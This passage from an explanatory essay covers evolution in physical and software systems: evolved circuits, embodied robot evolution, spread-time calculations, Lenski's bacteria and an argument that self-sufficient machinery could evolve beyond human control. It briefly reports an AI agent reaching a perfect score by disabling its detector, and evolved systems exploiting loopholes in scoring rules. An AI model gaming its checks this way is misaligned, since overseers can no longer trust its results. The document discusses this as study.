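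To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson held the outputs of as many cells as possible constant without harming performance. Only 32 cells had to keep working. Some of these had no wired path to the output, but holding one of them constant made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects, neither of which a simulation of the chip's logic would have included.

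The circuit also came to depend on the conditions in which it evolved. It worked across the 10-degree temperature range to which the chip had been exposed, but made errors outside that range. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

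This was still artificial selection, because Thompson wrote the scoring rule, although the chip's physics determined which circuits scored well. An earlier rule, which checked only whether the output counted as high or low, had failed because it gave no credit for small improvements.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to make ten transistors produce a signal of 25,000 cycles per second without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so the scoring rule also rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise. Half of the 20 runs produced working oscillators.

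Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They had apparently become radios, picking up and amplifying signals from nearby computers. These signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond test to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board, intended only to connect components, acted as an aerial.

Other circuits also relied on their surroundings. Some worked only while the oscilloscope used to measure them was plugged in, and others stopped working when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

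Bird and Layzell argue that it is impractical to evolve a new kind of sensor in a simulation, because evolution can only choose from the stimuli a programmer has listed. Nobody had listed the stimuli in Layzell's physical experiment, so evolution could make use of radio waves. One explanation for why simulated worlds stall is that their organisms can't evolve new senses, and evolving in the physical world is a good answer to that problem.

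This is only a partial answer, though. The radio evolved because it exploited a loophole in a scoring rule, much as one Darwin Gödel Machine agent got a perfect score by disabling its detector. Also, producing one new sense doesn't show that a physical system would keep producing more.

Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had built its own sensor, which Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask put electrodes in a dish of iron salts, and metal threads grew between them wherever the most current flowed. When the device responded as Pask wanted, it received more current, so it could grow more threads. After about half a day of training, it could distinguish a 50-cycle tone from a 100-cycle one. Pask's device learned rather than evolved, since it had no population or offspring, but it supports the claim that physical materials can respond to things no designer listed.

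### The reality gap

Despite these advantages, most researchers evolve robots in simulation because it is cheaper and usually faster. They then face the reality gap, the loss of performance when a design evolved in simulation runs in the physical world. For example, a program that never corrects its steering could drive straight in a simulation where the robot's wheels match perfectly, but a real robot with slightly mismatched wheels would curve off course.

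More accurate simulations help, but they take work to build and computing power to run. In the 1990s, Nick Jakobi proposed instead to simulate accurately only the features that a behaviour needs and add random noise to the rest, so that programs can't come to depend on the unrealistic parts. Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002), in *Embodied Evolution*, point out that the designer must already know which features matter, and that this gets harder with many robots or with complicated sensors such as cameras. Jakobi's method would also prevent discoveries like the radio, because it hides everything the designer considers irrelevant.

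Testing every candidate on real hardware avoids the gap but limits how much evolution is practical. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) discusses an experiment in which John Long's group raced three swimming robots towards a light and bred their flexible tails for ten generations. Because the robots swam in real water, the group didn't have to simulate how a tail pushes against it, but people made each new tail by hand. The experimenters had also designed the first robots, including their tails. Winfield observes that such an experiment can evolve a better backbone but not the first one. He prefers to run most generations in simulation and test regularly on real robots.

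Designs evolved on hardware can also work less well in a different physical setting. Thompson's circuit performed worse when placed a few millimetres from where it had evolved. Thompson proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well. That would make the circuits more reliable but leave them fewer physical quirks to exploit.

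### Robots that pass programs to each other

In all these experiments, a central computer selected which designs had offspring. In embodied evolution, the robots do this themselves. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2017) defines it by three features: no central authority selects the parents, the programs change while the robots are at work, and many robots evolve at once in the same place.

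Watson and colleagues built the first working example. They put eight robots, each 12 centimetres across, in a pen of 130 by 200 centimetres with a lamp in the middle. Each robot had two light sensors, two motors and a neural network with four weights. Each weight could take 16 values, so there were 65,536 possible programs. All the weights started at zero, which left the motors off.

Each robot kept a number called its energy, E, which ranged from 10 to 255. Reaching the lamp added 127, and a built-in routine then drove the robot back to the edge of the pen. From time to time, each robot could broadcast one randomly chosen weight, sometimes changed by one, to any robot within about 4 centimetres. Each broadcast used up one unit of energy. The chances of sending and accepting a weight were roughly

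P(send) = E/255 and P(accept) = 1 − E/255.

Suppose robot A has an energy of 204 and robot B has 51. A sends with a probability of 0.8 and B accepts with a probability of 0.8, so a weight passes from A to B with a probability of 0.64. B sends and A accepts with a probability of 0.2 each, so a weight passes from B to A with a probability of 0.04. Weights therefore pass from the more successful robot to the less successful one 16 times as often as the other way, without either robot having to measure the other's energy.

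Within 20 minutes, the robots were together reaching the lamp about four times a minute. By the end of the 140-minute runs, they did slightly better than robots running the researchers' best hand-written program, though the difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The hand-written program steered left and right towards the light. Many evolved programs made the robots drive in loops, always turning the same way but changing how tightly. The looping robots could use higher motor speeds. At those speeds the hand-written program tended to overshoot, because the robots read their light sensors too slowly. Watson and colleagues thought this might explain the evolved robots' slight advantage but did not test it.

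The eight robots did the copying, varying and selecting without a central computer. The selection was still artificial because the researchers chose the fitness function, under which reaching a lamp earned a robot the chance to spread its weights. The energy in the experiment was unrelated to the robots' electricity, which they drew from metal strips in the floor.

### Programs that spread by meeting other robots

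Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues, in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, removed the goal as well. Their method, mEDEA, has no fitness function. Every robot follows the same steps:

1. It runs one program for a fixed lifetime and keeps broadcasting that program to any robot within range.
2. It stores the programs it receives from others.
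3. At the end of the lifetime, it deletes its own program, picks one of the stored programs at random, changes it slightly and runs it.
4. If it has received no programs, it stops and waits for a passing robot to send one.

Each robot picks a program at random from its list, but programs that reach more robots are on more lists and so are more likely to be copied. A program is therefore more likely to spread if it keeps its robot moving and brings it near others. This selection happens only if each robot meets only some of the others. If every robot received every other robot's program, all the programs would have the same chance of being copied.

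The researchers simulated 100 robots for 75 generations in an arena with obstacles, then also required the robots to collect food to keep running. The number of active robots dropped and then recovered, and only three of 100 populations died out. To check that the programs had improved, they switched off mutation and made copies of programs from ten generations compete. Programs from later generations tended to take over more of the robots.

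In another experiment, the robots could sense the direction and distance of a "sun", an object that gave them no energy. Every 50 generations it moved to the other end of the arena. In a sample of runs with different population sizes and communication ranges, 59 per cent ended with the robots heading towards the sun and 8 per cent with them heading away from it. Among runs with populations of 50 or more, 85 per cent ended with all the robots heading towards it. The sun was useful as a meeting place, although nobody had rewarded robots for meeting there.

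The researchers repeated this experiment with up to 20 real robots, each about 7 centimetres across, in an arena of 2.8 by 2.3 metres. A generation lasted about 70 seconds. In the run they describe in most detail, 14 to 18 of the 19 robots were active at first, and many headed for the sun. After 400 seconds they stopped heading for the sun, and the number of active robots fell to eight. The behaviour then returned, and all 19 became active. When an experimenter moved the sun, the number of active robots fell to 14, then recovered to 18 as the robots gathered at the new place. Seven other runs gave similar results.

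The hardware caused problems that the simulation had not. The robots' bodies were nearly transparent to infrared light, so their sensors often missed one another. Colliding robots often couldn't exchange programs, and the onboard computers could update the controls only five times a second. mEDEA still worked, perhaps because it didn't have to score each robot with a fitness function, which would have needed reliable sensors. It only needs robots to meet and send each other messages.

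This is natural selection of programs by their physical surroundings, because nobody scored the robots or told them where to go. People still set the rules, as Ray did in Tierra, including how long a program ran and how far it could broadcast. They also gave a random new program to any robot that stayed inactive for five generations, though this happened mostly early on. The robots got the sun's position from a tracking system rather than their own sensors.

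The results don't show that such evolution would continue. A shorter account of the same method is titled *Environment-driven Open-ended Evolution with a Population of Autonomous Robots* (2012), but the runs on real robots lasted at most 45 minutes, or fewer than 40 generations. The programs were also very simple, and the main behavior that evolved was gathering in one place.

### Who makes the bodies?

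All the robots in these experiments existed before evolution began, and their programs reproduced by taking over other robots. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) therefore describes Watson's experiment as a more limited form of self-replication. *Embodied artificial evolution* is stricter, requiring that reproduction create new physical objects and that selection eliminate old ones.

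The difference affects what selection can favour. In mEDEA's food experiment, a simulated robot that ran out of energy got a refill at the end of the generation. A program could therefore spread to other robots and then drain its own, which would still be available for the next program. If robots had to build their own replacements, programs that wasted robots would eventually run out of them. Selection would then favour programs that kept their bodies in good condition, as it does in animals.

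Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015), in *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, evolved robots' bodies as well as their movements. An industrial arm, the "mother robot", built the robots by gluing together motorised and plain wooden cubes. Each design had one to five genes, and each gene specified how the arm should turn the structure built so far, pick up and turn a new cube, and glue it on top. The genes also set how each motor moved.

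The arm carried each finished robot to a test area, where a camera measured how far it travelled. The best designs survived unchanged, and altered or recombined versions of successful designs replaced the rest. The arm built 500 robots in all. The robots became fast enough that the researchers shortened the test from eight seconds to four for the last two experiments.

Building real objects ruled out many designs. The arm couldn't lift more than 550 grams, and a half-finished robot had to stand up by itself while the arm fetched the next cube. About 19 per cent of mutations to one-gene designs, and 55 per cent of mutations to three-gene designs, gave something the arm couldn't build or the researchers had excluded. A program checked each design and rejected these before the arm started building.

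People took the robots apart after each test and cleaned off the glue. They also supplied the arm that built the robots, and the genes didn't describe it. In von Neumann's terms, the arm was a constructor outside the replicator, so mutations could change what it built but not how it worked, just as mutations in Tierra couldn't change the simulator.

Some machines build copies of themselves. In 2005, Victor Zykov and colleagues demonstrated a small tower of swivelling cubes that picked up spare cubes and stacked them into another tower like itself. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues explain in *Robot Evolution* (2021) that this wasn't evolution because the copies were identical and the towers had no genes that could have passed on a difference. The towers also did only the last and easiest step of making a body, since people had to make the cubes, each of which already contained a motor and a computer.

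In 2025, Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues described "robot metabolism", in which machines grow by adding parts from their surroundings or from other robots. The parts are magnetic rods that can lengthen and shorten. A pyramid-shaped robot added a rod, used it like a walking stick, and moved downhill about two thirds faster. The work mostly concerns growth and repair, which are part of the upkeep that people do in nearly every system so far. But a factory has to make the rods, and the robots don't pass on differences to offspring.

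The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, from 2019, comes closer to combining reproduction with heredity. Its equipment prints body parts, and a robot arm adds ready-made computers, batteries, sensors and motors without a person handling the robot. These robots have sensors, unlike the mother robot's offspring. But Eiben and colleagues note that no 3D printer could yet produce a complete robot with its processor and battery.

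| System | What makes new bodies | Do offspring inherit differences? | What determines which designs spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson's light-seekers | Nothing, since programs move between existing robots | Yes, in the program | Energy points for reaching a lamp |
| mEDEA | Nothing, since programs move between existing robots | Yes, in the program | Meeting other robots |
| Mother robot | A robot arm, from supplied cubes | Yes, in body and movement | Distance travelled in a test |
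| Zykov's cubes | The towers, from supplied cubes | No | Nothing, since all copies are the same |
| Autonomous Robot Evolution | Printers and an arm, using some ready-made parts | Yes, in body and program | Tests that people design |

No system in the table combines bodies that make other bodies, inherited differences and selection without a goal. Winfield calls evolutionary robotics "robot husbandry" because people breed the robots much as farmers breed animals. The term fits the mother robot well but fits mEDEA less well, since nobody chose what to breed for in mEDEA.

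People can choose to stay in charge of robot reproduction. Eiben and colleagues recommend that robots reproduce only in central facilities, where people could count the offspring, test them and shut the process down. They worry that robots could otherwise multiply until they used up local resources, or evolve harmful ways of doing a task, such as cutting up car tyres for the rubber. They consider it very unlikely, though conceivable, that robots would find another way to reproduce. It is even less likely because the robots need ready-made processors, which somebody has to supply.

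### Why a fleet of robots doesn't evolve

Cars and household robots already carry cameras and other sensors into places their makers never modelled. They learn from what happens there, but usually through a company that retrains their software. Tesla, for example, collects recordings from customers' cars, trains its driving software on them, and sends the new version to the cars over the internet.

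This is learning under central selection, and it can work in almost the opposite way to natural selection. If one of 10,000 household robots running the same program falls down the stairs, the maker can add the recording to its training data, and the next update teaches all 10,000 to avoid stairs. The robot that fell influences the next version more than any other. Under natural selection, its program would probably leave fewer copies.

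The fleet also lacks heritable variation, because every robot gets the same update. A company can create some by sending one version to half the fleet and another to the rest, then keeping whichever does better. But the company decides what "better" means, so this is breeding. A robot that learns the layout of its owner's home differs from other robots, but it isn't evolving unless later robots inherit what it learned.

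For natural selection to work locally, three things would have to change. Robots would have to keep different programs instead of replacing them with a shared update. They would also have to pass those programs to other robots without needing the company's approval, and do so at rates that depended on what happened to them in the world. The robots running mEDEA met all three conditions, which shows that the technical obstacles are small when the programs are simple.

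The commercial obstacles are larger. Suppose robot vacuum cleaners in a block of flats exchanged programs whenever two came within range. A program that kept its robot near the front door would come within range of more robots than one that cleaned the bedrooms, so it could spread through the building even if it cleaned less well. The company would also lose the advantage of pooling every robot's experience, and might be liable for programs it had never tested. Makers usually prevent such exchanges by having their machines accept only software with the company's digital signature.

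Even if programs spread this way, a factory would still build the robots' bodies. For the bodies to evolve too, what happened to each robot would have to affect which designs the factory built next, without a person or a fixed rule choosing them.

### Landry and Ellen's argument

The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, have considered what would happen if machinery no longer needed people at all. They imagine self-sufficient machinery that learns, repairs itself and makes its own replacement parts. Their argument goes roughly like this:

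1. The machinery consists of many parts, both software and hardware, and these parts change as the system learns and as it replaces them.
2. Each part has many effects on its surroundings, and some of those effects change how likely it is that parts like it will persist or get made again.
3. Parts whose effects favour their own continuation therefore become more common, whatever goals the designers gave the system.
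4. Artificial parts need different conditions from living things, so this selection gradually pushes the environment towards conditions that suit machines and harm people.
5. No control system could prevent this indefinitely, because it can't detect, predict and correct all the effects that selection acts on.

Ellen calls the predicted result "substrate-needs convergence", where the substrate is the material the machinery is made of. The argument doesn't require the machines to want to survive or to turn against anyone. It treats them much as Lewontin treated anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits.

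The evolved circuits partly support the second and third steps. Thompson's unconnected cells and Layzell's radios affected selection in ways the experimenters hadn't predicted, even though each had designed the whole set-up. An industrial system with billions of parts would have far more unplanned effects. A safety check that measured only what its designers had listed would miss some of them.

But an unplanned effect can contribute to evolution only if the part's successors inherit whatever caused it. If a motor happens to wear in a way that makes it last longer, the factory will still build the next one from the original drawing. Software could copy that drawing almost perfectly, and a system could prevent changes by keeping several copies and comparing them. In Hintze's experiments, exact copying stopped evolution in 12 populations, although no one intended it to.

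Landry and Ellen could reply that machinery has to keep learning to cope with a changing world, so its designs can't all stay fixed. Some of what it learns would pass into later designs as heritable variation. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on how the machinery revises its designs. If it tested every revision centrally and sent the same one everywhere, as car companies do, there would be little variation among parts for selection to act on.

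Animals are evidence that a system of varying parts can last without perfect control over those parts. An animal's cells vary and divide, and control fails when a cell that divides faster than its neighbours spreads at the body's expense, which is how cancer develops. Yet most animals suppress such cells long enough to reproduce, and animals have existed for hundreds of millions of years.

The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because natural selection among whole animals produced and maintains their defences against cancer. An animal with poor defences tends to leave fewer offspring, while better-defended animals continue the population. A single worldwide industrial system would have no rivals to replace it if its controls failed. If there were several competing systems, others could replace one that failed, but competition would favour whichever grew best, which might not be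 the safest for people.

The fourth step also needs its own evidence. Selection wouldn't necessarily make the air poisonous just because machines could operate in air that people couldn't breathe, since machines that already work in ordinary air gain nothing by poisoning it. Competition for land, energy and materials seems a more likely source of harm, but its severity would depend on how fast the machinery grew and whether people could still limit it.

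The argument is strongest for many separate groups of self-sufficient machines that revise their own designs without central approval. Under those conditions, the machines' effects on the world would influence which designs spread, as meetings between robots did in mEDEA. The argument is much weaker as a proof that no controller could prevent such evolution, because that requires showing that every possible safeguard would eventually fail. None of the robot experiments tested safeguards against selection or involved machinery that could make its own processors, motors and batteries.

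## How fast could evolution run at the pace of the real world?

A variant with a 10 per cent advantage needs about 276 generations to take over a population of a million. That could take seconds in a large simulation, six weeks for bacteria in a laboratory, and a year and a half for a replicator whose generations last two days. A major innovation can take far longer, because the right variant has to arise before it can spread.

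### Why a physical generation takes longer

A simulator runs as fast as its processor can calculate each step, so simulated time need not match real time. Tierra's ancestor program copied itself in 813 steps, which a processor running 100 million simulated steps a second would finish in about eight millionths of a second.

A physical robot has to perform the task in real time. In *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, Floreano and Mondada (1994) evolved programs that drove a small wheeled robot around a corridor. Each program controlled the robot for 24 seconds. The best ones reached 48 millimetres per second, so they could cover little more than a metre in that time, even with a faster computer.

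Simulation isn't always much faster than real time, though. Floreano and Mondada pointed out that a real camera could take a picture sooner than a computer of the time could simulate the scene, the camera and the image. Computers are much faster now, but detailed simulations are still slow. The experiments in *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2021) included 469,650 simulated tests of 50 seconds each, or 6,523 hours of robot time. The simulations took 13.59 days, which is only 20 times faster than real time.

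### How long a better variant takes to spread

Suppose a variant's numbers grow by a factor of about 1 + a per generation relative to the rest of the population, where a is its advantage. It starts as one individual in a population of N, so it has about N competitors. By the time it has almost taken over, there are about N copies of it for each remaining competitor. The ratio of copies to competitors has therefore grown by a factor of N × N. For small a, growing by a factor of 1 + a is nearly the same as growing by e^a, so the number of generations, T, satisfies

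e^(aT) = N², which gives T = (2/a) ln N.

*Interference of Competing Beneficial Mutations on Recombining Chromosomes* (Stephan and Laurent, 2026) gives the same expression for a variant that spreads from one copy to all but one member of the population.

If the advantage a is 0.1 and the population N is a million, ln N is 13.8 and the time T is 20 × 13.8, or about 276 generations. The variant is in the minority for the first half of that time. With a population of a billion, T would rise to only 414 generations, but halving the advantage would double it.

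| Replicator | Generation time | 276 generations | 31,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital organism, on 1,000 processors | 8 milliseconds | 2 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Robot tested for an hour, with a million robots | 1 hour | 11.5 days | 3.5 years |
| Bacteria at 6.6 generations a day | 3.6 hours | 6 weeks | 13 years |
| Replicator that doubles every two days | 2 days | 18 months | 170 years |

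(The last column is how long one population of bacteria took to evolve the use of a new food, as described below.)

The digital figure is for programs like Tierra's ancestor. A million of them need 813 million steps per generation, which would take one processor about eight seconds at 100 million steps a second. Sharing the work among 1,000 processors would cut this to eight milliseconds, ignoring communication time. The robot figure depends even more on hardware. One robot testing a million programs in turn would need 114 years per generation.

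In the last row, each copy makes another every two days and nobody removes any. (Two days is probably too short for AI on household devices, since Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate as "every few days".) One copy could become a million in 40 days, long before a variant with a 10 per cent advantage could take over. Most copies in the first spread would therefore be of whatever version came first.

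The formula assumes that the population size and the advantage stay constant, offspring reliably inherit the advantage, every individual competes with every other, and no other improvement is spreading. It also leaves out the time before the variant arises and the risk that it dies out early. If individuals with the variant leave a random number of offspring averaging 1.1 (a Poisson distribution), a line starting with one of them dies out about 82 per cent of the time.

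When these assumptions fail, the variant usually spreads more slowly. According to *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations*, variants move in slow waves through a population that is spread out in space. Copying errors can also keep the variant from taking over completely, as in the error-threshold model. In the Avida experiments described in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, programs had 0.85 mutations per generation, and the logic operations that evolved ended up in only 84.5 per cent of programs on average, despite large rewards. Lowering the mutation rate to 0.5 raised that average to 90 per cent.

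### The record from Lenski's bacteria

In February 1988, Richard Lenski put identical *E. coli* bacteria into 12 flasks. Every day since, apart from some interruptions, researchers have moved 1 per cent of each population into fresh food. The bacteria grow back 100-fold, which takes log₂ 100 = 6.6 doublings, or generations, so 500 generations take 75 days (Fox and Lenski, 2015, *From Here to Eternity*).

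By late November 2025, the experiment had reached 82,500 generations, according to *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025). Without interruptions, it would have reached about 92,000. It had paused for moves and the pandemic, and the researchers had also waited for populations that had fallen behind.

Food and human labour set this pace. The bacteria use up their glucose and stop growing until the next transfer. In other conditions, microbes can go through tens of generations a day (*Microbial Experimental Evolution*). People had made more than 12,000 transfers by the start of 2025, and one lab manager, Neerja Hajela, had made 4,349 of them.

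The frozen samples allow a direct check of the spread-time formula. Stanek, Cooper and Lenski (2009), in *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment*, traced a mutation that raised fitness by about 5 per cent. On their scale, the mutant doubles 1.05 times while its ancestor doubles once, so the ratio of mutants to ancestors grows by a factor of 2^0.05 per generation, and *a* is about 0.035. For a flask of 500 million cells, the formula gives about 1,160 generations.

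| Generation | Sampled bacteria with the mutation |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0 of 51 |
| 1,000 | 14 of 31 (45%) |
| 1,500 | 29 of 30 (97%) |

The formula's total time is about right, but the last stage was slower than it predicts. At a = 0.035, the mutation should have gone from 45 to 97 per cent in just over 100 generations, and every sample should have had it by generation 1,500. Stanek and colleagues found the reason by making bacteria from generation 1,000 compete. Those with the mutation were only 0.75 per cent fitter, because those without it had acquired other improvements. With that smaller advantage, the formula predicts 92 per cent at generation 1,500, close to what they found.

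Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) mentions that the bacteria have become larger and start growing sooner in fresh food, and that lineages coexist for long periods instead of replacing each other. The most striking change came in 2003, after about 31,000 generations, when bacteria in one flask began to feed on citrate. The flasks had always contained citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't eat it in those conditions.

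Even with a = 0.1, a variant could take over a flask in about 400 generations, so the population spent nearly all of those 31,000 generations waiting for the necessary mutations to arise. The other 11 populations still couldn't use citrate in August 2024, at around 80,000 generations. The last column of the table above therefore shows how long an innovation can take but doesn't predict when robots or software would produce one.

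### The record from one robot

Floreano and Mondada's corridor experiment tested 80 programs per generation, one after another, on a single robot. Each program got 80 actions of 0.3 seconds, followed by five seconds of random driving so that the next program wouldn't start where the last one had stopped. A generation should therefore have taken 80 × 29 seconds, or 38.7 minutes, which matches the reported time of about 39 minutes. A run of 100 generations took 65 hours, though the best programs were nearly as good by generation 50 as at the end.

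In a later, longer experiment, described in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada gave the robot a battery that recharged whenever it crossed a black patch in one corner of its arena. The fitness function rewarded speed and keeping away from walls, but not recharging. However, programs that recharged could earn points for longer, and they took over. The best one returned to the patch with less than two seconds of charge left. The run lasted 10 days and covered 240 generations of 100 programs, an average of one hour per generation.

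The robot's battery was simulated and lasted about 20 seconds, which let the researchers finish the experiment in 10 days. The real battery lasted 40 minutes and took another 30 to recharge, and they estimated that the experiment would have taken about six years with it.

Simulating the whole robot is faster still. *Evolving Symbolic Controllers* (2007) ran 250 generations of 150 programs on a simulated robot of the same model in one to three hours. That is roughly 80 to 240 times as many generations per hour as in the 10-day run, although the tasks were different.

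These generation counts are low compared with 276, partly because the populations were small and partly because the differences between programs were large. A program that leaves twice as many offspring as its competitors can take over a population of 100 in about 13 generations. A breeder can also increase the effect of small differences by changing the scoring rule, which nobody can do with natural selection.

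### What more robots can and cannot do

With 80 robots, Floreano and Mondada could have tested each generation of the corridor experiment in 29 seconds and all 100 generations in 48 minutes. More robots would not have shortened this, because each generation descends from the winners of the last and can't be tested until those winners are known. With 100 robots, the six-year battery experiment would have taken about three weeks, but each generation would still have taken at least as long as a battery lasts.

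Robots can switch to a new program without waiting for the slowest robot to finish. In mEDEA, for example, each robot could change its program as soon as its own lifetime ended. But within a lineage, a parent still has to run before its offspring can.

Extra robots can also test each program several times, which reduces the effect of luck, or test more programs, which finds rare improvements sooner. If the programs can't exchange code, testing more of them helps less as the population grows, because more improvements arise at the same time in different lineages and most are lost when one lineage displaces the others. *Experimental evolution and genome sequencing reveal variation in levels of clonal interference* cites theoretical work in which this interference increases with both population size and mutation rate.

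Robots also wear out. *Environmental Adaptation of Robot Morphology and Control through Real-world Evolution* (2020) describes a trade-off between searching thoroughly and keeping the robot in good condition. A worn motor can make a good program perform badly, so a long experiment may not compare earlier and later programs fairly.

### Rare events and slow consequences

Suppose a fault occurs on average once in 10,000 hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 robots would have a 95 per cent chance of encountering it within 30 hours, while a single robot would need more than three years to have the same chance. More robots shorten the wait because the faults happen independently, but they don't shorten the wait for an event that affects the whole fleet at once, such as an unusually cold winter.

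Rare events also select weakly. If an event kills half of the unprotected robots once every 1,000 generations, a variant that protects against it has an average advantage of (ln 2)/1,000, or about 0.0007 per generation. It would need about 40,000 generations to take over a population of a million. Protection could easily disappear before the event happens. A variant that lacks this protection and reproduces 1 per cent faster grows about 20,000-fold relative to the protected robots between events, and each event only halves its numbers.

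Adding more robots doesn't make slow consequences appear sooner. If a driving style ruins a motor after five years, a thousand robots will still take five years to reveal it. Programs that reproduce every hour would go through nearly 44,000 generations in that time, so a harmful style could spread through the whole population before the first motor failed. Engineers can speed up wear by running motors hot or overloading them, but then they are selecting for driving styles that keep motors working in that test, which may not match five years of ordinary use.

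If programs were copied only after their long-term effects were known, a generation might take five years, and the 276 generations in the first example would take almost 1,400 years.

### Simulation with regular real tests

Winfield prefers a compromise, simulation with regular real-world tests, but this saves a limited amount of time. If the simulator is 100 times faster than real time and every 50th generation runs in the real world, evolution runs about 34 times faster than it would entirely in the real world. Even an infinitely fast simulator would make it only 50 times faster, because the real generations would still take just as long.

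In *Evolutionary online behaviour learning and adaptation in real robots* (2017), Silva, Correia and Lyhne Christensen evolved programs in simulation and then continued evolving them on real robots. Each simulated run had 100 programs, 100 generations and ten trials per program. At 30 seconds each, those 100,000 trials would have taken a real robot 35 days. The stage on real robots lasted one hour and allowed 120 tests. More accurate simulations tended to produce better programs, and continuing on the real robots was worthwhile even when the simulated solutions didn't transfer well.

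Silva and colleagues also started some runs from random programs on the real robots, and these too produced capable programs within an hour. One task used the same scoring formula as the 1994 corridor experiment, which took about 4,000 tests to get close to its best result. The comparison is rough because the robots and arenas differed, but it suggests that a better evolutionary algorithm can save as much time on simple tasks as a simulator does.

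This approach again requires a simulator, and someone has to decide what it should include. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007) describes a partial remedy, in which the robot carries its own simulator and adjusts it to match what actually happens. This can correct the amount of friction, for example, but it can't add radio waves to a simulator that lacks them. Real tests can reveal such an effect, but evolution can then use it only in the occasional generation that is tested in the real world.

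### Learning within a lifetime

Floreano and Mondada added obstacles to the battery arena. Even when they introduced the obstacles gradually, a run of almost 1,000 hours produced programs that could reach the charger from only a few starting positions. They then suggested that a robot that learns can try many settings without waiting for a new generation.

Learning reduces the number of generations more reliably than the number of tests. In *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems*, each robot that learned went through 100 times as many tests as one that didn't. The extra tests are worthwhile when robots take a long time to build. If building one takes ten hours, 100 tests of 50 seconds add less than an hour and a half. If the robot already exists and evolution only changes its program, the same tests could make each generation 100 times longer.

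A robot can learn without a simulator, but it needs a signal of success during its life, and that signal is a proxy goal. People usually choose the signal. In principle it could evolve instead, as hunger and pain did in animals, but evolving a good one would take many generations.

### Inheriting what others have learned

Offspring that inherit what their parents learned don't have to repeat the same trials, as with the small language models that left notes for later copies. Such inheritance can also produce much larger improvements in one generation than a random mutation usually does, which raises *a* and shortens the time to spread.

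The drawback is that offspring also inherit mistakes. If a robot wrongly learns to avoid a safe corridor, that mistake normally disappears when the robot stops running. If its offspring start with the same belief, they may never enter the corridor and find out that it is safe. The process needs no simulator, but any flaw in the learning signal can now do harm over many generations.

Evolution can also run faster when lineages borrow parts from each other. When two improvements arise in lineages that can't exchange code, one lineage usually displaces the other and then has to evolve the lost improvement again. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* explains that recombination (mixing genes from different parents) can speed up adaptation by bringing such improvements together. Silva and colleagues' robots similarly exchanged programs and combined parts of them.

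Robots can also copy a useful module to each other, so it can spread even if its owner doesn't outbreed the rest. If each robot that has the module gives it to one more robot every day, it can reach a million robots in 20 days. But a useless module, like the vacuum-cleaner program that waits by the front door, could spread the same way unless robots test what they receive. Testing takes time or requires a proxy for usefulness. Robots also need a common format for modules. Bacteria share one because they inherited the same genetic code, but robots would probably get theirs from a designer.

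Starting from programs that have already evolved can also help. In *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, Floreano found that evolved robot programs adapted very quickly to important changes in their surroundings. The trouble with obstacles shows that this doesn't work for every change.

### Designing the variation

Designed changes could save the most time because they shorten the wait for a useful variant. That wait took up most of the 31,000 generations before bacteria used citrate. Suppose one random change in 10,000 is beneficial, compared with one designed change in 20. At an hour per test, finding an improvement would take an average of 20 hours with designed changes and more than a year with random ones.

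This brings back a designer, whether a person or a language model, but not necessarily a breeder, because the surroundings could still determine which designs spread. The designer's knowledge of how the world works replaces a simulator and has similar gaps. An engineer who knew how to build a tone detector would probably not have proposed Thompson's circuit, which included cells with no wired path to the output. Adding some random changes would allow such discoveries, though more tests would fail.

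Good designs don't shorten the tests. If a robot's battery lasts 40 minutes, a program for recharging it has to run for most of the 40 minutes before anyone can see whether the robot returns in time.

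## Who copies and selects software today, and could that change?

People still decide which software to copy, but so many developers, companies and users make these decisions that nobody controls the overall result. Researchers disagree about whether this means AI is already under natural selection, and about how close AI is to evolving without people.

### How software spreads today

Programmers usually build on existing code by reusing libraries (ready-made collections of code), copying fragments from each other, and "forking" projects, which means copying a whole project and developing it separately. Valverde, Vidiella and Duran-Nebreda (2025), in *The Evolutionary Ecology of Software*, call this evolution by tinkering and describe a model in which a program grows one file at a time. Each new file links to a few existing files picked at random and copies some of their links. The model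 leaves out what the program is for, yet it reproduces several patterns that nobody chooses in real programs, even though engineers choose to add each file. In one such pattern, a great many files depend on a few others.

Popularity also affects which software spreads. Programmers tend to learn the languages that others already use, so languages compete for programmers. In another model that Valverde and colleagues describe, a language's advantage comes from its popularity, and the number of languages that survive equals the number that one programmer typically knows.

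Copying can leave a whole industry worse off. Between 1977 and 1982, publishers of Atari 2600 console games reused more and more code, and the games' code became less complex before the market crashed in 1983. Games for the VIC-20, a home computer of the same period, kept their complexity, and that machine declined because a better one replaced it. Two machines aren't enough to establish that copying caused the crash, but Valverde and colleagues think it contributed.

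The largest AI models spread under tighter control. A company trains a model and decides whether to release it, and customers then choose among the released models. But if the company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, fine-tune them (train them further) or merge them with another model's weights.

| Software | Copying | Varying | Selecting | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source library | Developers | Developers, often with AI | Developers who build on it | Volunteers and companies |
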